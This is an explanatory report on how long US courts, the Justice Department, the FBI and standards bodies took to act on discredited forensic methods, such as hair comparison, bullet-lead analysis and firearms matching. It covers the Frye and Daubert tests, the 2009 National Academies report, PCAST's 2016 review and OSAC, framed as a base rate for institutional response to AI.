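# How Long Courts and Agencies Took to Act on Discredited Forensic Science, and What That Predicts for AI

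## How forensic evidence reaches a jury, and how to time its correction

Forensic science is the use of scientific methods to answer questions in legal cases, such as whose fingerprint is on a glass, how a fire began, or which gun fired a bullet. American courts have heard such evidence for about a century. For several methods, scientists eventually showed that experts could not do what they had told juries they could. Laboratories, police and judges then took years, and in some places decades, to change course, and some still have not.

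Most of the record comes from five methods. In microscopic hair comparison, an examiner judges under a microscope whether two hairs could have come from the same person. In bullet-lead analysis, FBI chemists measured trace elements in bullets and inferred whether two of them shared a source. Arson investigators examine burn marks and debris for signs that someone set a fire on purpose. In bite-mark comparison, dentists try to match an injury on skin to a suspect's teeth. In eyewitness identification, which depends on police procedure rather than laboratory work, a witness picks a person from a line-up or a set of photographs. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, reviewed much of forensic science in a 2009 report, and its recommendations have a separate history.

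The time these corrections took gives a base rate for how quickly courts and agencies will adapt to AI. A base rate is how often or how fast something happened in comparable past cases. It is only as reliable as the dates behind it, and those dates are hard to interpret without knowing how an expert's opinion is admitted in court and what it takes to exclude it later.

### One boot print

Suppose police find a boot print under a broken window and send the state crime laboratory a suspect's boots and a photograph of the print. An examiner compares tread and scuff marks and concludes that the left boot made the print. The prosecutor then lists the examiner as an expert witness. An expert may give the jury an opinion, while ordinary witnesses mostly have to testify only to what they saw and heard.

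Admissibility is whether the judge lets the jury hear that opinion. It generally comes up only if the defence objects, usually in a written motion before trial. The National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025), a handbook for judges, explains that federal judges need not make a finding about an expert's reliability when nobody objects. A challenge therefore depends heavily on whether the defence lawyer knows enough science to see a problem and can pay for an expert to explain it. If she objects, the prosecutor, as the party offering the testimony, has to justify it. What the prosecutor must show depends on where the trial takes place.

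### The Frye test

The older rule dates from 1923. James Alphonso Frye, on trial for murder in Washington, D.C., wanted the jury to hear the results of a lie test that tracked his blood pressure. *Frye's Backstory* (2014) focuses on Frye and the test's inventor, the psychologist William Moulton Marston. The trial judge refused to admit the results, and the appeal court agreed. In *Frye v. United States*, the judges wrote that a method must have won "general acceptance in the particular field in which it belongs", and that the blood-pressure test had not. Federal and state courts widely adopted this rule, known as the Frye test.

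A judge applying the Frye standard mainly has to find out whether scientists accept a method. Aguiar's *An Analysis of the Frye Standard* quotes a New York trial court that said in 2005 that judges there do not determine whether a method is reliable, only whether scientists agree that it is. This spares the judge from doing science but leaves open whose agreement counts. If the relevant field is footwear examiners, the boot print passes easily, because people who earn their living by a method tend to accept it. A field that included statisticians and experimental psychologists might disagree. California's Supreme Court addressed this in 1994 by asking for a consensus from a typical cross-section of the qualified scientific community.

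Another weakness of the test is that courts developed it for novel methods, so a lawyer attacking a technique that juries have heard about for forty years may struggle to get a hearing.

### The Daubert test

In 1993 the US Supreme Court replaced the Frye test in federal courts when it decided *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, in which two families blamed the anti-nausea drug Bendectin for birth defects. The justices held that Rule 702, the federal rule on expert testimony in force since 1975, did not make general acceptance the sole test. The judge must instead find it more likely than not that the expert's method is reliable. The Court suggested considering whether the method has been or could be tested, whether it has been peer reviewed, how often it gives wrong answers, whether standards control its use, and how widely the field accepts it. Chief Justice Rehnquist, dissenting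 on this point, objected that judges would have to become "amateur scientists".

The boot print does poorly on some of these. In 2016 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a panel of scientists, reviewed several comparison methods and found no studies that established the validity of footwear analysis, as Koehler recounts in *How Trial Judges Should Think About Forensic Science Evidence* (2018). Without such studies there is no error rate to report. PCAST asked for "foundational validity", meaning evidence from repeated tests that a method can give correct answers at a known error rate. For methods that rely on an examiner's eye, this evidence has to come from black-box studies, in which examiners judge samples whose true source the researchers know, so the researchers can count errors. Firearms comparison had one well-designed black-box study, with an error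 rate of about 1 in 66, and PCAST wanted more than one.

Jurors come to court with very different estimates of error rates. Koehler describes a survey in which people guessed how often examiners err in five forensic fields, and the median guesses ran from 1 in 100,000 for document examination to 1 in 10 million for DNA. Some witnesses are no better informed. *Up to the Courts* (2018), an article in the judges' journal *Judicature*, recounts how, in 2008, Jed Rakoff, a federal trial judge in New York, asked a firearms examiner for his method's error rate. The examiner answered that it was zero, because "in every case I've testified, the guy's been convicted."

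Not every judge presses so hard, and those who would rather not can find support in *Daubert*. The Supreme Court made the judge a gatekeeper in that opinion, but it also said that cross-examination is the proper way to attack "shaky but admissible" evidence. Daniel Capra writes in *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* (2024) that "there is language in *Daubert* for everyone." Capra is a law professor who, since 1996, has been reporter to the committee that drafts the federal evidence rules.

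Daubert binds only federal courts. States choose their own tests, and many were slow to adopt Daubert. NCJI's *State-by-State Compendium Standards of Evidence* (2023) lists seven states that still used some form of the Frye test in July 2023: California, Illinois, Minnesota, New York, North Dakota, Pennsylvania and Washington. Several others had tests of their own. Maryland's highest court moved to Daubert in 2020, twenty-seven years after the federal courts, and conceded in the ruling that it was late. Georgia adopted Daubert for civil suits in 2005 but for criminal cases only in 2022, so for seventeen years its courts used an older test in criminal cases than in civil ones. Bernstein and Jackson's *The Daubert Trilogy in the States* found that only a few states had adopted Daubert together with the two later Supreme Court rulings that complete it.

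### Why appeal courts defer

Suppose the judge admits the boot-print opinion, the jury convicts, and the defendant appeals. The first of those later rulings, *General Electric Co. v. Joiner* (1997), limits what the appeal court can do. Robert Joiner, an electrician with lung cancer, blamed PCBs, chemicals in the transformers he had repaired. The trial judge excluded his experts, who had relied partly on studies of infant mice injected with massive doses. An appeal court reversed, reasoning that decisions to exclude experts called for especially close review. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed, holding that appeal courts may overturn a trial judge's ruling on expert testimony only for "abuse of discretion", whether the judge admitted the expert or excluded him.

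Two years later, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled on a tyre analyst's testimony about a fatal blowout. In *Kumho Tire Company, Ltd. v. Carmichael* (1999), it held that judges must screen the testimony of every kind of expert for reliability, including engineers and people who testify from experience. It also gave trial judges as much latitude in choosing how to test reliability as in deciding whether testimony is reliable, so a judge may use all five Daubert factors, only some of them, or different ones.

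Kumho Tire requires judges to assess the reliability of expert testimony based on technical skill, as well as testimony based on science. That ought to defeat one common defence of forensic methods. After the PCAST report, the president of the National District Attorneys Association wrote to President Obama that these methods are partly technical skills and need not meet scientific standards of validity. But a judge can decide that training and long experience are a fair measure of a boot-print examiner's reliability, and an appeal court will rarely interfere.

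Under Joiner, two judges in the same courthouse can rule opposite ways on the same method, and both rulings can be upheld on appeal. An appeal court that finds no abuse of discretion has not found that the method works, though later readers can easily take it that way. In 2006 a federal appeal court found no error in letting a jury hear that footwear identification had an error rate of zero. Since 2019, Alaska's appeal judges have instead decided afresh whether a method is scientifically valid, deferring to the trial judge only on preliminary facts, so one appeal there could settle the question for the whole state.

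### The 2000 and 2023 amendments

In 2000 the federal rulemakers wrote the Supreme Court's three rulings into Rule 702. An expert's testimony now had to rest on sufficient facts, come from reliable methods, and apply those methods reliably to the case. Many federal judges continued to treat the sufficiency of the facts and the application of the methods as questions for the jury, so they admitted the testimony and left its flaws to cross-examination.

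Capra traces the next amendment to a 2016 phone call in which Eric Lander, who co-chaired the PCAST project, asked whether the committee could "change a comma" in Rule 702 and attach a long official note on forensic standards. It could not, and Capra then drafted a separate rule that would have required prosecutors to prove a forensic method repeatable, reproducible and accurate. The committee rejected it, partly because nobody had a clear definition of "forensic" and partly because singling out the field would look bad, given the institutions behind it. Capra's next draft barred any expert from overstating conclusions. It came with a digest of reported federal criminal cases in which forensic experts had overstated their findings about a quarter of the time. The Justice Department replied that its own testimony guidelines would solve the problem, and this draft failed too.

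The version that took effect on December 1, 2023, is more modest. The party offering an expert must show the judge that each requirement is more likely than not met, and the opinion must stay within what the method supports. In the official note, the rulemakers tell forensic experts to avoid claiming absolute certainty when their method is subjective. They spent six years on the change, much of which repeats what they thought they had said in 2000.

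### Precedent, pleas and finality

Courts must follow the rulings of higher courts, and they look to other courts for guidance even when they don't have to. This makes law predictable, but it also means that a judge deciding whether to admit a boot-print opinion will find many earlier decisions admitting such opinions, and can cite them without asking whether anyone ever tested the method. Koehler finds this reasoning common. Judge Harry Edwards, who co-chaired the committee behind the 2009 report, rejected the argument from long use: "It's just many years of doing it incorrectly." Some states also have rules that make it easier to admit established methods. Virginia doesn't require proof that a method is reliable if it is familiar and accepted enough, and West Virginia requires judges to screen only novel science. Examiners, in turn, had little reason to answer their critics while judges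 kept admitting the evidence.

Most cases end before a judge rules on the forensic evidence. State courts, which federal Rule 702 does not govern, handle the bulk of American prosecutions, and the great majority of convictions come from guilty pleas. A defendant who learns that the laboratory has matched his boot may well plead guilty to a lesser charge, with no hearing and no judge asking about error rates. Capra lists guilty pleas that defendants would not otherwise have entered among the possible harms of overstated testimony. Excluding a method in court therefore affects plea bargains only indirectly, through prosecutors who expect to lose the evidence at trial. When a laboratory stops making the comparison, prosecutors have no new report to use in bargaining.

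Once a defendant has pleaded guilty or lost the ordinary appeals, courts apply the principle of finality, which holds that a finished case should stay finished. They have practical reasons for this, because witnesses die, memories fade, and victims want an end. But researchers can still discredit the forensic methods used in a case after it is closed. If they discredit boot-print comparison ten years after a conviction, the prisoner needs post-conviction relief, a court order that undoes or reopens a conviction after the ordinary appeals have ended. To get it, the prisoner first needs a law that allows relief on those grounds.

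### Start dates, milestones and unfinished delays

Timing a correction takes a start date and an end date, and both involve a choice.

Any of five milestones can serve as the end point. The agency that uses the method may stop, the profession may change its written standard, courts may exclude the method or limit what experts can say about it, officials may review old cases in which it played a part, or prisoners may gain a legal route to relief. These can happen in any order, and a method can reach one and never reach another. The court milestone is the hardest to date because, across fifty states and a federal system, the first ruling against a method can come long before the last. A date therefore means little without the name of the court. *Up to the Courts* notes that judges have been readier to limit testimony than to exclude it. Some let an examiner describe how two fingerprints resemble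 each other but not say how likely a chance resemblance would be. Such a limit counts as reaching the milestone, even if jurors hardly notice the difference.

The delay can be counted from the first published test showing that the method fails, or from the first authoritative report saying so. A report is easy to date, and officials cannot plausibly claim to have missed it, but it tends to come late. Koehler points out that academics had made much the same criticisms decades before the 2009 and 2016 reports, so counting from a report makes institutions look faster than they were. Counting from a first test can be unfair to them, because validity is established or undermined over many studies and seldom settled by one. If nobody had tested a method, there may be no failed test to count from.

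In wax comparison, an invented method, examiners match drips at a crime scene to a particular candle. In 1990 researchers publish a test in which examiners pick the wrong candle a third of the time, but laboratories keep using the method. In 2008 a national panel of scientists reviews the evidence and calls the method unreliable, and in 2010 the state's supreme court bars it. The court took 2 years to act if the delay is counted from the panel's report, and 20 if it is counted from the test. Both figures are correct, but the courts' defenders will quote the first and their critics the second, so a delay quoted without its start date is close to useless.

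Suppose that by December 2026 the state still has no law letting people convicted on wax evidence reopen their cases. We would then know only the delay's minimum length, 18 years from the report or 36 from the test. Statisticians call such an observation censored. Dropping unfinished delays from a comparison makes institutions look faster than they are, because the slowest cases are the most likely to be unfinished. If three delays stand at 4 years, 6 years and "30 so far", the two finished delays average 5 years. Counting the third as if it ended today raises the average to about 13, which is still too low. The median is safer because it is 6 years however long the third delay lasts.

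## The 2009 National Academies report and what became of its recommendations

For forensic science as a whole, February 18, 2009 is the hardest date for officials to dispute as the start of the delay. On that day the National Academies released the National Research Council's *Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States* (2009), a study that Congress had ordered in November 2005 and the Justice Department had paid for. Senators had found plenty of analysis of what DNA laboratories needed but almost none of what the rest of the field needed.

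The Academies formed the study committee in the fall of 2006. It included forensic practitioners and lawyers as well as scientists, as Congress had asked. Judge Harry Edwards co-chaired it. The committee met eight times in 2007 and 2008 and heard from federal officials, police, crime laboratory directors and defence lawyers.

The committee's central finding was that nuclear DNA analysis, which compares genetic material from the cell's nucleus, was the only forensic method rigorously shown to connect evidence to a specific person or source consistently and with high certainty.

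The finding was that proof was missing for one kind of claim, that evidence came from a particular person or object. The committee did not evaluate each discipline in detail because it thought that unfeasible. It noted that fingerprint comparison had more research behind it than bite-mark comparison, and that a method too weak to identify one person could still narrow the range of possible sources. A boot print, for example, may show a boot's make and size even if it can't be tied to one pair. For most methods that rely on an examiner's eye, researchers had not run the studies needed to test them, and the members saw "no evident reason why such research cannot be conducted."

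The National Academies committee did not expect judges to force reform. It found that, according to most reported criminal cases, trial judges rarely excluded or limited testimony from the prosecution's experts, and appeal courts routinely upheld decisions to admit it. Appeal courts seemed more willing to question trial judges' decisions in civil suits, where both sides are more likely to have experts.

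### The institute Congress never created

The committee therefore looked for an agency to lead the field. It thought the National Science Foundation was good at research but too distant from crime laboratories. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, had only a modest forensic programme and limited ties to practitioners. The committee objected most firmly to the Justice Department, because the department exists to enforce the law and the members held that whoever governs forensic science must serve defendants as well as prosecutors.

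The report's first recommendation asked Congress to create a National Institute of Forensic Science, outside law enforcement and with its own funding. Congress cannot directly run state and local laboratories, but the institute could offer them conditional grants. Nearly all the other recommendations depended on the institute. Twelve of the thirteen name it, and the exception asks laboratories to check the quality of their own work. The committee urged Congress to adopt its other ideas even without an institute, but did not say who else should carry them out.

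A House subcommittee took up the findings on May 13, 2009, twelve weeks after publication, according to the House Judiciary Committee's hearing record, *National Research Council's Publication "Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States"* (2009). Senator Patrick Leahy introduced reform bills in 2011 and 2014, but neither passed. More than seventeen years after the report's release in February 2009, Congress has still not created the institute it recommended.

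As a substitute, the Justice Department and NIST agreed in 2013 to set up a National Commission on Forensic Science to advise on policy and the Organization of Scientific Area Committees (OSAC) to handle technical standards. The 2009 committee had considered both the Justice Department and NIST for the job of governing the field and rejected them.

### The National Commission, 2013 to 2017

The Commission had about forty members, including laboratory directors, prosecutors, defence lawyers, judges, police and academic scientists. The Deputy Attorney General and the director of NIST co-chaired it. A proposal needed a two-thirds vote, so no single group could pass one alone. By its last meeting the Commission had adopted 43 documents, according to the National Commission on Forensic Science's *Reflecting Back* (2017). Twenty were recommendations for action by the Attorney General, and 23 were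 statements of the members' views.

The Department acted on some of these recommendations. It adopted a revised code of professional conduct for its own laboratories and committed to changing what it discloses to defendants before trial. It also reworded grant programmes so that states could spend the money on accreditation, the outside inspection that certifies a laboratory's procedures. None of these changes bound state or local laboratories, which do most of the country's forensic work. The Commission had also wanted laboratories to notify defendants and victims when an error affected an earlier report, but the Department adopted only part of the code containing that duty. The Commission's members listed the question of how to find people decades later as unfinished work.

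The Commission's charter ran for two years at a time, and Attorney General Eric Holder renewed it once, in April 2015. On April 10, 2017, at the thirteenth meeting, members learned that Attorney General Jeff Sessions would let it expire on April 23. Six of the Commission's scientists had written to ask for a renewal. According to *Department of Justice to End National Commission on Forensic Science* (Costakes, 2017), Sessions said that an internal committee without independent scientists would work out the next steps. The National District Attorneys Association applauded the expiry, according to the American Statistical Association's *Department of Justice announces it will not renew National Commission* (2017).

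*The Justice Department's Explanation for the End of the National Commission* (2017), from Forensic Science, Statistics & the Law, takes a calmer view than most. It argues that everyone present knew the Commission was never meant to be permanent and that the decision was entirely predictable. That is fair, but it also shows how weak the arrangement was. An attorney general could end an advisory body with a two-year charter by doing nothing, whereas closing an institute created by statute would have required an act of Congress.

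The members' last drafts covered what a laboratory report should contain and how examiners should present statistics to a jury, but neither got two-thirds of the vote.

### PCAST rates the methods one by one

In 2015, while the Commission was still at work, President Obama asked his science council, PCAST, whether scientists could do more to ensure the validity of forensic evidence. A working group led by the geneticist Eric Lander reviewed more than 2,000 papers, gathered information from FBI scientists and others, and consulted legal advisers, including nine current or former federal judges. PCAST published *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* on September 20, 2016.

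The 2009 committee had declined to rate methods individually. PCAST rated seven for foundational validity. For a method that depends on an examiner's judgment, this required black-box studies with enough examiners and realistic samples, and a good score applied only to the kind of sample studied. PCAST (2017) summarized the results in an addendum approved on January 6, 2017.

| Method | Evidence PCAST found |
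|---|---|
| DNA from one person or a simple mixture | Clear evidence of validity |
| Fingerprints | Clear evidence of validity |
| DNA from complex mixtures | Valid within a limited range, roughly up to three contributors with the suspect supplying at least 20% |
| Firearms | One properly designed study, so short of the standard |
| Bite marks | No supporting study |
| Footwear, tied to one particular shoe | No supporting study |
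| Microscopic hair comparison | No supporting study |

The firearms verdict drew the most argument because examiners had published many studies. Most used what PCAST called set-based designs. The extreme version is the closed set, in which the gun that fired each test bullet is always among the guns supplied, so an examiner need only pick the closest match. In a real case the right gun may be missing. PCAST calculated that closed-set studies had understated the rates of false matches and inconclusive answers by more than a hundredfold. The one study without this flaw came from the Ames Laboratory in 2014. It found an error rate of 1 in 66, which could be as high as 1 in 46 given the size of the sample.

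PCAST also advised the Attorney General to stop offering evidence from methods that lacked foundational validity, and advised federal judges to stop admitting it. NAAG, the association of state attorneys general, read this as covering complex DNA mixtures, bite marks, firearms, footwear and hair.

### The objections, and PCAST's answers

The Justice Department, under the same president who had asked for the study, objected to it on the day it was published. Attorney General Loretta Lynch suggested that the Department would ignore the conclusions, and the FBI called them overbroad, according to The Intercept (2021). The Department complained that PCAST had missed "numerous published research studies" that met PCAST's own criteria, and said this omission discredited the review.

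PCAST responded to its critics by asking for the studies they thought it had missed. Twenty-six organisations and individuals replied, citing more than 400 papers, the vast majority of which PCAST had already reviewed. None of them supplied another properly designed study of firearms analysis, or any that validated bite-mark analysis. In late December 2016 the Department of Justice told PCAST that it had no additional studies to offer, so the critics failed to show that the review was incomplete.

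Firearms examiners argued about study design. ATF, the federal firearms agency, complained that PCAST had not addressed studies submitted to it, and the examiners' own association said that treating a single study as the benchmark showed a "fundamental lack of understanding." Kaminar set out both objections for Texas prosecutors. OSAC's firearms subcommittee defended set-based tests because examiners often begin a case by sorting a pile of ammunition. PCAST replied that examiners tell juries that one bullet came from one gun, and that only a test of that claim can support it. Stephen Bunch, a former FBI examiner, made a more careful case. He agreed that set-based designs have a problem but thought that some could still be informative after adjustment. Even with adjustment, his own study of eight FBI examiners gave an upper limit of 4.3% for false matches, about twice the limit from the Ames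 study and high enough to be worth telling a jury.

Several forensic organisations argued that a method could be valid without a black-box study. Some cited research suggesting that no two fingerprints or shoes are identical. PCAST called such research a useful start, but it doesn't show whether an examiner can reliably tell two similar shoes apart from a smudged print. Others pointed to experience, accreditation or training, but examiners learn little from experience if they never find out the right answer. The 2009 committee had contrasted this with medicine, where doctors can often follow a patient and learn whether the diagnosis was correct. OSAC's fingerprint subcommittee compared examiners to doctors who rely on judgment to treat patients when evidence is limited. PCAST pointed out that patients consent to this and that no rule of evidence governs a doctor's hunch.

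The same subcommittee had a better point when it feared that, with little research money available, a rush of black-box studies could take funding from work on replacing human judgment with measurable, objective methods. PCAST largely agreed for fingerprints, where examiners had already passed black-box testing. For an untested method, it offered a choice between testing the examiners and giving up testimony based on the method while scientists developed an objective one.

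A trade group for crime laboratories also called PCAST's members biased, and Ely (2016) argued in *Analysis of September 19, 2016 PCAST Report*, a memo for prosecutors, that the people who wrote the report and advised on it had already taken sides. The charge had some basis, since Edwards had co-chaired the 2009 committee and Jed Rakoff, another adviser, sat on the National Commission. But bias would have mattered most if it had led PCAST to overlook good studies, and the critics had a chance to supply any that it missed.

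The National District Attorneys Association protested that examiners "reliably used" these methods every day and called the proposals "scientifically irresponsible". Daily use shows that courts accept a method, but PCAST had asked whether examiners get the right answer.

### The Justice Department's formal rejection

On January 13, 2021, a week before President Trump left office, the Justice Department published a longer, unsigned statement rejecting PCAST's reasoning. The department explained that several courts had recently cited PCAST when limiting what firearms examiners could say. Those rulings, and others that cite the 2009 report, belong with the history of bite-mark evidence.

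The Department argued that PCAST had applied the wrong standards because pattern comparison is not metrology, the science of measurement. It said examiners look at two samples and give a conclusion in words. That is mostly true, but it does little to support the objection. A conclusion such as "This bullet came from this gun" is still right or wrong, and researchers can count the errors without measuring anything on the bullet.

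The Department also objected that PCAST required studies to meet all nine of its design criteria, when scientists have no single recognised way to validate a method. This objection has some force against a rigid checklist. But PCAST had already given most of the reply in its addendum four years earlier, which said that scientists may argue over the design of a study but there is "no room for debate about the absolute requirement for empirical testing". Even if the Department preferred a different kind of test, it would still need results from such a test for each method it defended.

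The Department's last point was that no single error rate fits every laboratory, examiner and case. This is correct, and the 2009 committee had asked researchers to separate average performance from that of individual examiners. An average is still a better guide for jurors than their own guesses.

Critics asked the next administration to withdraw the statement. The Innocence Project's *January 13, 2021 DOJ Statement on PCAST report* (2021) went to the acting attorney general in February. Democracy Forward's *Request for Correction Under the Information Quality Act* (2021) followed in June and formally demanded a retraction on behalf of the Union of Concerned Scientists. Temple Law School's *"Trumpian" Forensics* (2021) noted that the Department had waited four years to publish an unsigned attack. More scientists joined the call in August, by which time Lander had become President Biden's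 science adviser. The Department's archived press release, last updated in February 2025, has no retraction notice.

### The Department's rules on wording

The Department did change how its own experts describe their findings. It was already drafting rules on expert wording in 2016, when PCAST asked for revisions, and in 2017 the National Association for Public Defense urged it to continue after the Commission closed. Starting in 2018, it issued the final rules one discipline at a time, under the title Uniform Language for Testimony and Reports.

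Under these rules, an FBI fingerprint examiner may still tell a jury that two prints came from the same source. The examiner may not claim to have excluded every other source, to be 100% certain, or to use a method with a zero error rate. These limits would have ruled out the answer the firearms examiner gave Rakoff in 2008. But the rules don't require examiners to volunteer how often their field makes errors, although PCAST had called proper reporting of error rates essential whatever courts decided about admissibility.

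The Justice Department adopted its rules voluntarily, and state and local examiners are free to ignore them. The first became final nine years after the 2009 report. The Department cited these rules in opposing Capra's draft on overstated conclusions, which helped defeat a reform that would have bound every federal court.

### OSAC in late 2026

The Commission has ended, but OSAC, also part of the 2013 agreement, still operates. Its subcommittees write standards for forensic work or select them from outside bodies such as ASTM International. OSAC lists standards that pass review on a public Registry, and laboratories decide for themselves whether to follow them.

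In January 2024, NIST counted 178 standards on the Registry, and 150 laboratories and other forensic providers from 31 states had declared that they used at least some of them. By September 2026, according to NIST's *OSAC Standards Bulletin* (2026), the Registry held 262 standards and more than 290 providers were taking part.

It is unclear what share of forensic providers the 290 participants represent. An OSAC notice reprinted as Foster + Freeman's *OSAC Expands Outreach to Non-Traditional Laboratories* puts the number of recognised laboratories at 410, but adds that thousands or even tens of thousands of small operations, many of them inside police departments, also do forensic work. If all the participants were recognised laboratories, they would make up about 70% of that group, but 290 is under 3% of ten thousand small providers. Taking part also commits a provider to little, because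 the form in NIST's *OSAC Registry Standards List* (2024) lets a laboratory mark each standard as fully or partly in use, undecided, or one it will not adopt.

A standard also does not show that a method works. Five of the fourteen standards added in September 2026 cover staff training. Good training makes examiners more consistent with one another, but they can still all make the same mistake.

Funding has been a worry throughout. The 2009 committee left it to congressional budget staff to estimate the cost of its plans. PCAST wanted NIST to evaluate forensic methods, and by early 2017 NIST had a plan to do so, subject to funds. It has since published reviews of a few methods. *Whither OSAC* (Forensic Science, Statistics & the Law, 2017) transcribes an exchange at the Commission's last meeting in which a member asked a Justice Department official who would pay for OSAC in future. NIST reorganised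 OSAC in October 2025 after a review meant to focus resources. NIST's *OSAC Redefines Structure, Authorities, and Processes for Greater Impact* lists the changes. The number of subcommittees fell from 22 to 19, and two of the three that closed covered fire investigation and forensic dentistry, the fields behind some of the worst errors. The separate statistics group also closed, but every main committee gained a voting seat for a statistician. OSAC was taking public comments on draft standards until November 30, 2026, and ASTM has begun a standard on how forensic laboratories should govern their use of AI.

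### The thirteen recommendations in December 2026

Most of the information below comes from the Commission's closing document and NIST's bulletins. Nearly all the actions in the third column were voluntary or applied only to federal laboratories.

| No. | What the committee asked for | What followed | What never happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An independent National Institute of Forensic Science | The Justice Department and NIST set up the Commission (2013) and OSAC (2014) | Congress did not create the institute |
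| 2 | Standard terms and model laboratory reports | Justice Department wording rules for its own examiners (from 2018) | No wording binds all laboratories; the Commission's draft on report contents failed (2017) |
| 3 | Research on accuracy, error and validity | Black-box studies of fingerprints and firearms; federal fellowships for researchers | PCAST still found no supporting study for bite marks, footwear or hair (2017) |
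| 4 | Money to move laboratories out of police and prosecutors' control | Washington, D.C. (2012) and Houston (2014) moved theirs independently | Congress did not offer the money |
| 5 | Research on examiner bias, and procedures to limit it | The Commission and OSAC set up groups on human error; OSAC gave such experts votes on its main committees (2025) | No national procedures for all forensic analyses |
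| 6 | Joint work with NIST on measurement and protocols | 262 standards on the OSAC Registry (September 2026) | Laboratories can still decline to use them |
| 7 | Mandatory accreditation of laboratories and certification of examiners | Federal grants began to support accreditation (2016) | No national requirement; the Commission left certification unresolved |
| 8 | Routine quality control in every laboratory | The Commission recommended tracing the causes of errors | No national duty to do so |
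| 9 | A national code of ethics | The Justice Department adopted a revised code for its own laboratories (by 2017) | No means of enforcing a code nationally |
| 10 | Graduate programmes, and training for lawyers and judges | Federal postdoctoral fellowships; a general call for a curriculum from the Commission | No institute to build the graduate programmes |
| 11 | Medical examiners in place of coroners | A federal report on accreditation (2016) and the first grants for pathology fellowships (2017) | Congress did not pay to replace coroners, and many counties keep them |
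| 12 | Fingerprint databases that work together nationwide | OSAC listed a common data format (2020) | No institute to lead the national effort |
| 13 | Training for disasters and terrorist attacks | The Commission proposed a national disaster call centre | Congress did not fund the training through an institute |

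## Hair comparison and bullet-lead analysis: methods the FBI could stop by itself

Almost everything the 2009 committee proposed depended on laboratories that no single body controlled. The FBI had more control over two methods. Its laboratory was the only one in the United States that compared bullet lead (Cole and Thompson, 2005, *Lawyers Should View Scientific Evidence With Critical Eye*), and it ran the courses in which hundreds of state examiners learned to compare hairs. The FBI could change its own use of either method by internal decision. Reviewing old convictions meant finding trial records in courthouses around the country, and no end to the hair review has been announced.

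### How chemists matched bullets

Firearms examiners normally compare the scratches that a gun barrel leaves on a bullet. They cannot do this if police never find the gun or the bullet is too mangled, so from the 1960s the FBI offered to compare the metal instead. Its chemists measured trace elements in a bullet from the crime scene and in unused cartridges that the suspect owned.

The National Research Council's *Forensic Analysis* (2004) describes the procedure. An examiner took three samples from each bullet and measured their arsenic, antimony, tin, copper, bismuth, silver and cadmium with a spectrometer, which identifies elements by the light they give off when heated. For each element, the examiner calculated the average and a range of two standard deviations (a measure of how widely repeated measurements scatter) on either side. If the ranges for two bullets overlapped on all seven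 elements, the examiner called the bullets "analytically indistinguishable" and told the jury that they probably came from the same "source".

The overlap test makes it easy for bullets to match. Suppose the crime-scene bullet averages 0.70% antimony and the suspect's bullet 0.73%, each with a standard deviation of 0.01 points. The averages are three standard deviations apart, but the test allows two standard deviations either side of each average. The ranges therefore run from 0.68 to 0.72 and from 0.71 to 0.75, and the bullets match on antimony. The FBI's written protocol used an even looser method called "chaining", in which examiners compared bullets one after another and sorted them into groups. If bullet A resembled B and B resembled C, all three could land in one group even if A and C differed. FBI staff told the Council's committee that they had dropped chaining for the overlap test,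 though nobody had rewritten the protocol, and they put the chance of a false match at 1 in 2,500. The committee wanted to replace both methods with standard statistical tests that estimate measurement error from many bullets, not just the few in one case.

The committee found the chemistry sound and the equipment the best available. The problem was inferring a bullet's source from a match. American bullet makers buy lead that smelters have recycled mostly from car batteries. Many throw scrap from their own production into the melt at random times, and some store finished cartridges in bins where different batches mix. A uniform batch of lead might yield anywhere from 12,000 to 35 million small-calibre bullets, enough to fill between 240 and 700,000 boxes of fifty. The FBI had also found as many as 14 distinct compositions in a single box. A bullet could therefore match cartridges the suspect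 had never owned and fail to match others from his own box.

How much a match proves also depends on where the ammunition was sold. If one batch supplied most of the shops in a small town, half the gun owners there might have matching bullets. The committee tried to find out how manufacturers distributed ammunition, but the data either did not exist or were trade secrets. No one knew how often two separate batches had the same composition by chance, either.

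### Nineteen months to a permanent stop

The FBI had already begun looking for weaknesses. According to an FBI notice from February 2004, it commissioned a statistical study in 2000 and set up internal review teams in 2001. In 2002 it asked the Council for an outside review, and the Council's thirteen-member committee published its findings on February 10, 2004.

The committee did not tell the FBI to stop bullet-lead analysis. It thought examiners could properly testify that matching composition made two bullets more likely to have come from the same batch, if they also explained how many bullets a batch might contain. It ruled out any mention of boxes of ammunition, any claim about when a bullet was made, and any probability that a bullet came from the defendant.

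The FBI suspended the test after the report, studied the recommendations for fourteen months, and permanently ended the test on September 1, 2005. The main reason, according to the FBI (2007), was that neither scientists nor manufacturers could say what a match meant. *Results of the FBI Laboratory's Evaluation of Compositional Bullet Lead Analysis Testimonies* (LeBeau, 2013), a laboratory insider's account, adds that the recommended statistical methods conflicted and that journalists were calling the test "junk science". The FBI still maintained that its earlier reports were correct and that the method had a valid foundation. That is defensible for the measurements, but jurors had also heard testimony that went beyond them.

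The courts acted at about the same time. In early 2005 a New Jersey appeal court rejected the test and reversed Michael Behn's murder conviction. His sister Jacqueline had spent years trying to clear him, and Gallagher (2005), in *Shooting Holes in Bullet Analysis*, credits her with helping to start the challenge to the method. The FBI did not disclose until late March 2005 that it had suspended the test more than a year earlier (Post, 2005, *FBI bullet test misses target*). A defence lawyer preparing for trial in 2004 could cite the Council's report but may not have known that the FBI had stopped using the test.

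### Telling people about old bullet-lead cases

On the day the Council's report came out, the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL, 2004) asked for old cases to be reopened. The FBI waited until it had made its final decision, then wrote to about 300 state, local and foreign agencies that had received positive match reports since 1966, according to *FBI Drops Controversial Bullet Tests* (Sniffen, 2005). The letters asked the agencies to pass a copy to prosecutors, and the FBI also told the prosecutors' and defence lawyers' associations and the Innocence Project. It did not write to prisoners. A prisoner would learn of the problem only if a crime laboratory told a prosecutor, the prosecutor told a defence lawyer, and the lawyer remembered the client.

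In November 2007, after reporting by *The Washington Post* and CBS News, the FBI admitted that its message about bullet-lead analysis may not have been clear or reached the right people. It sent a second round of letters and asked prosecutors for trial transcripts. By its count, it had done the analysis in about 2,500 cases between the early 1980s and 2004, and prosecutors had used the results at trial in fewer than a fifth of them.

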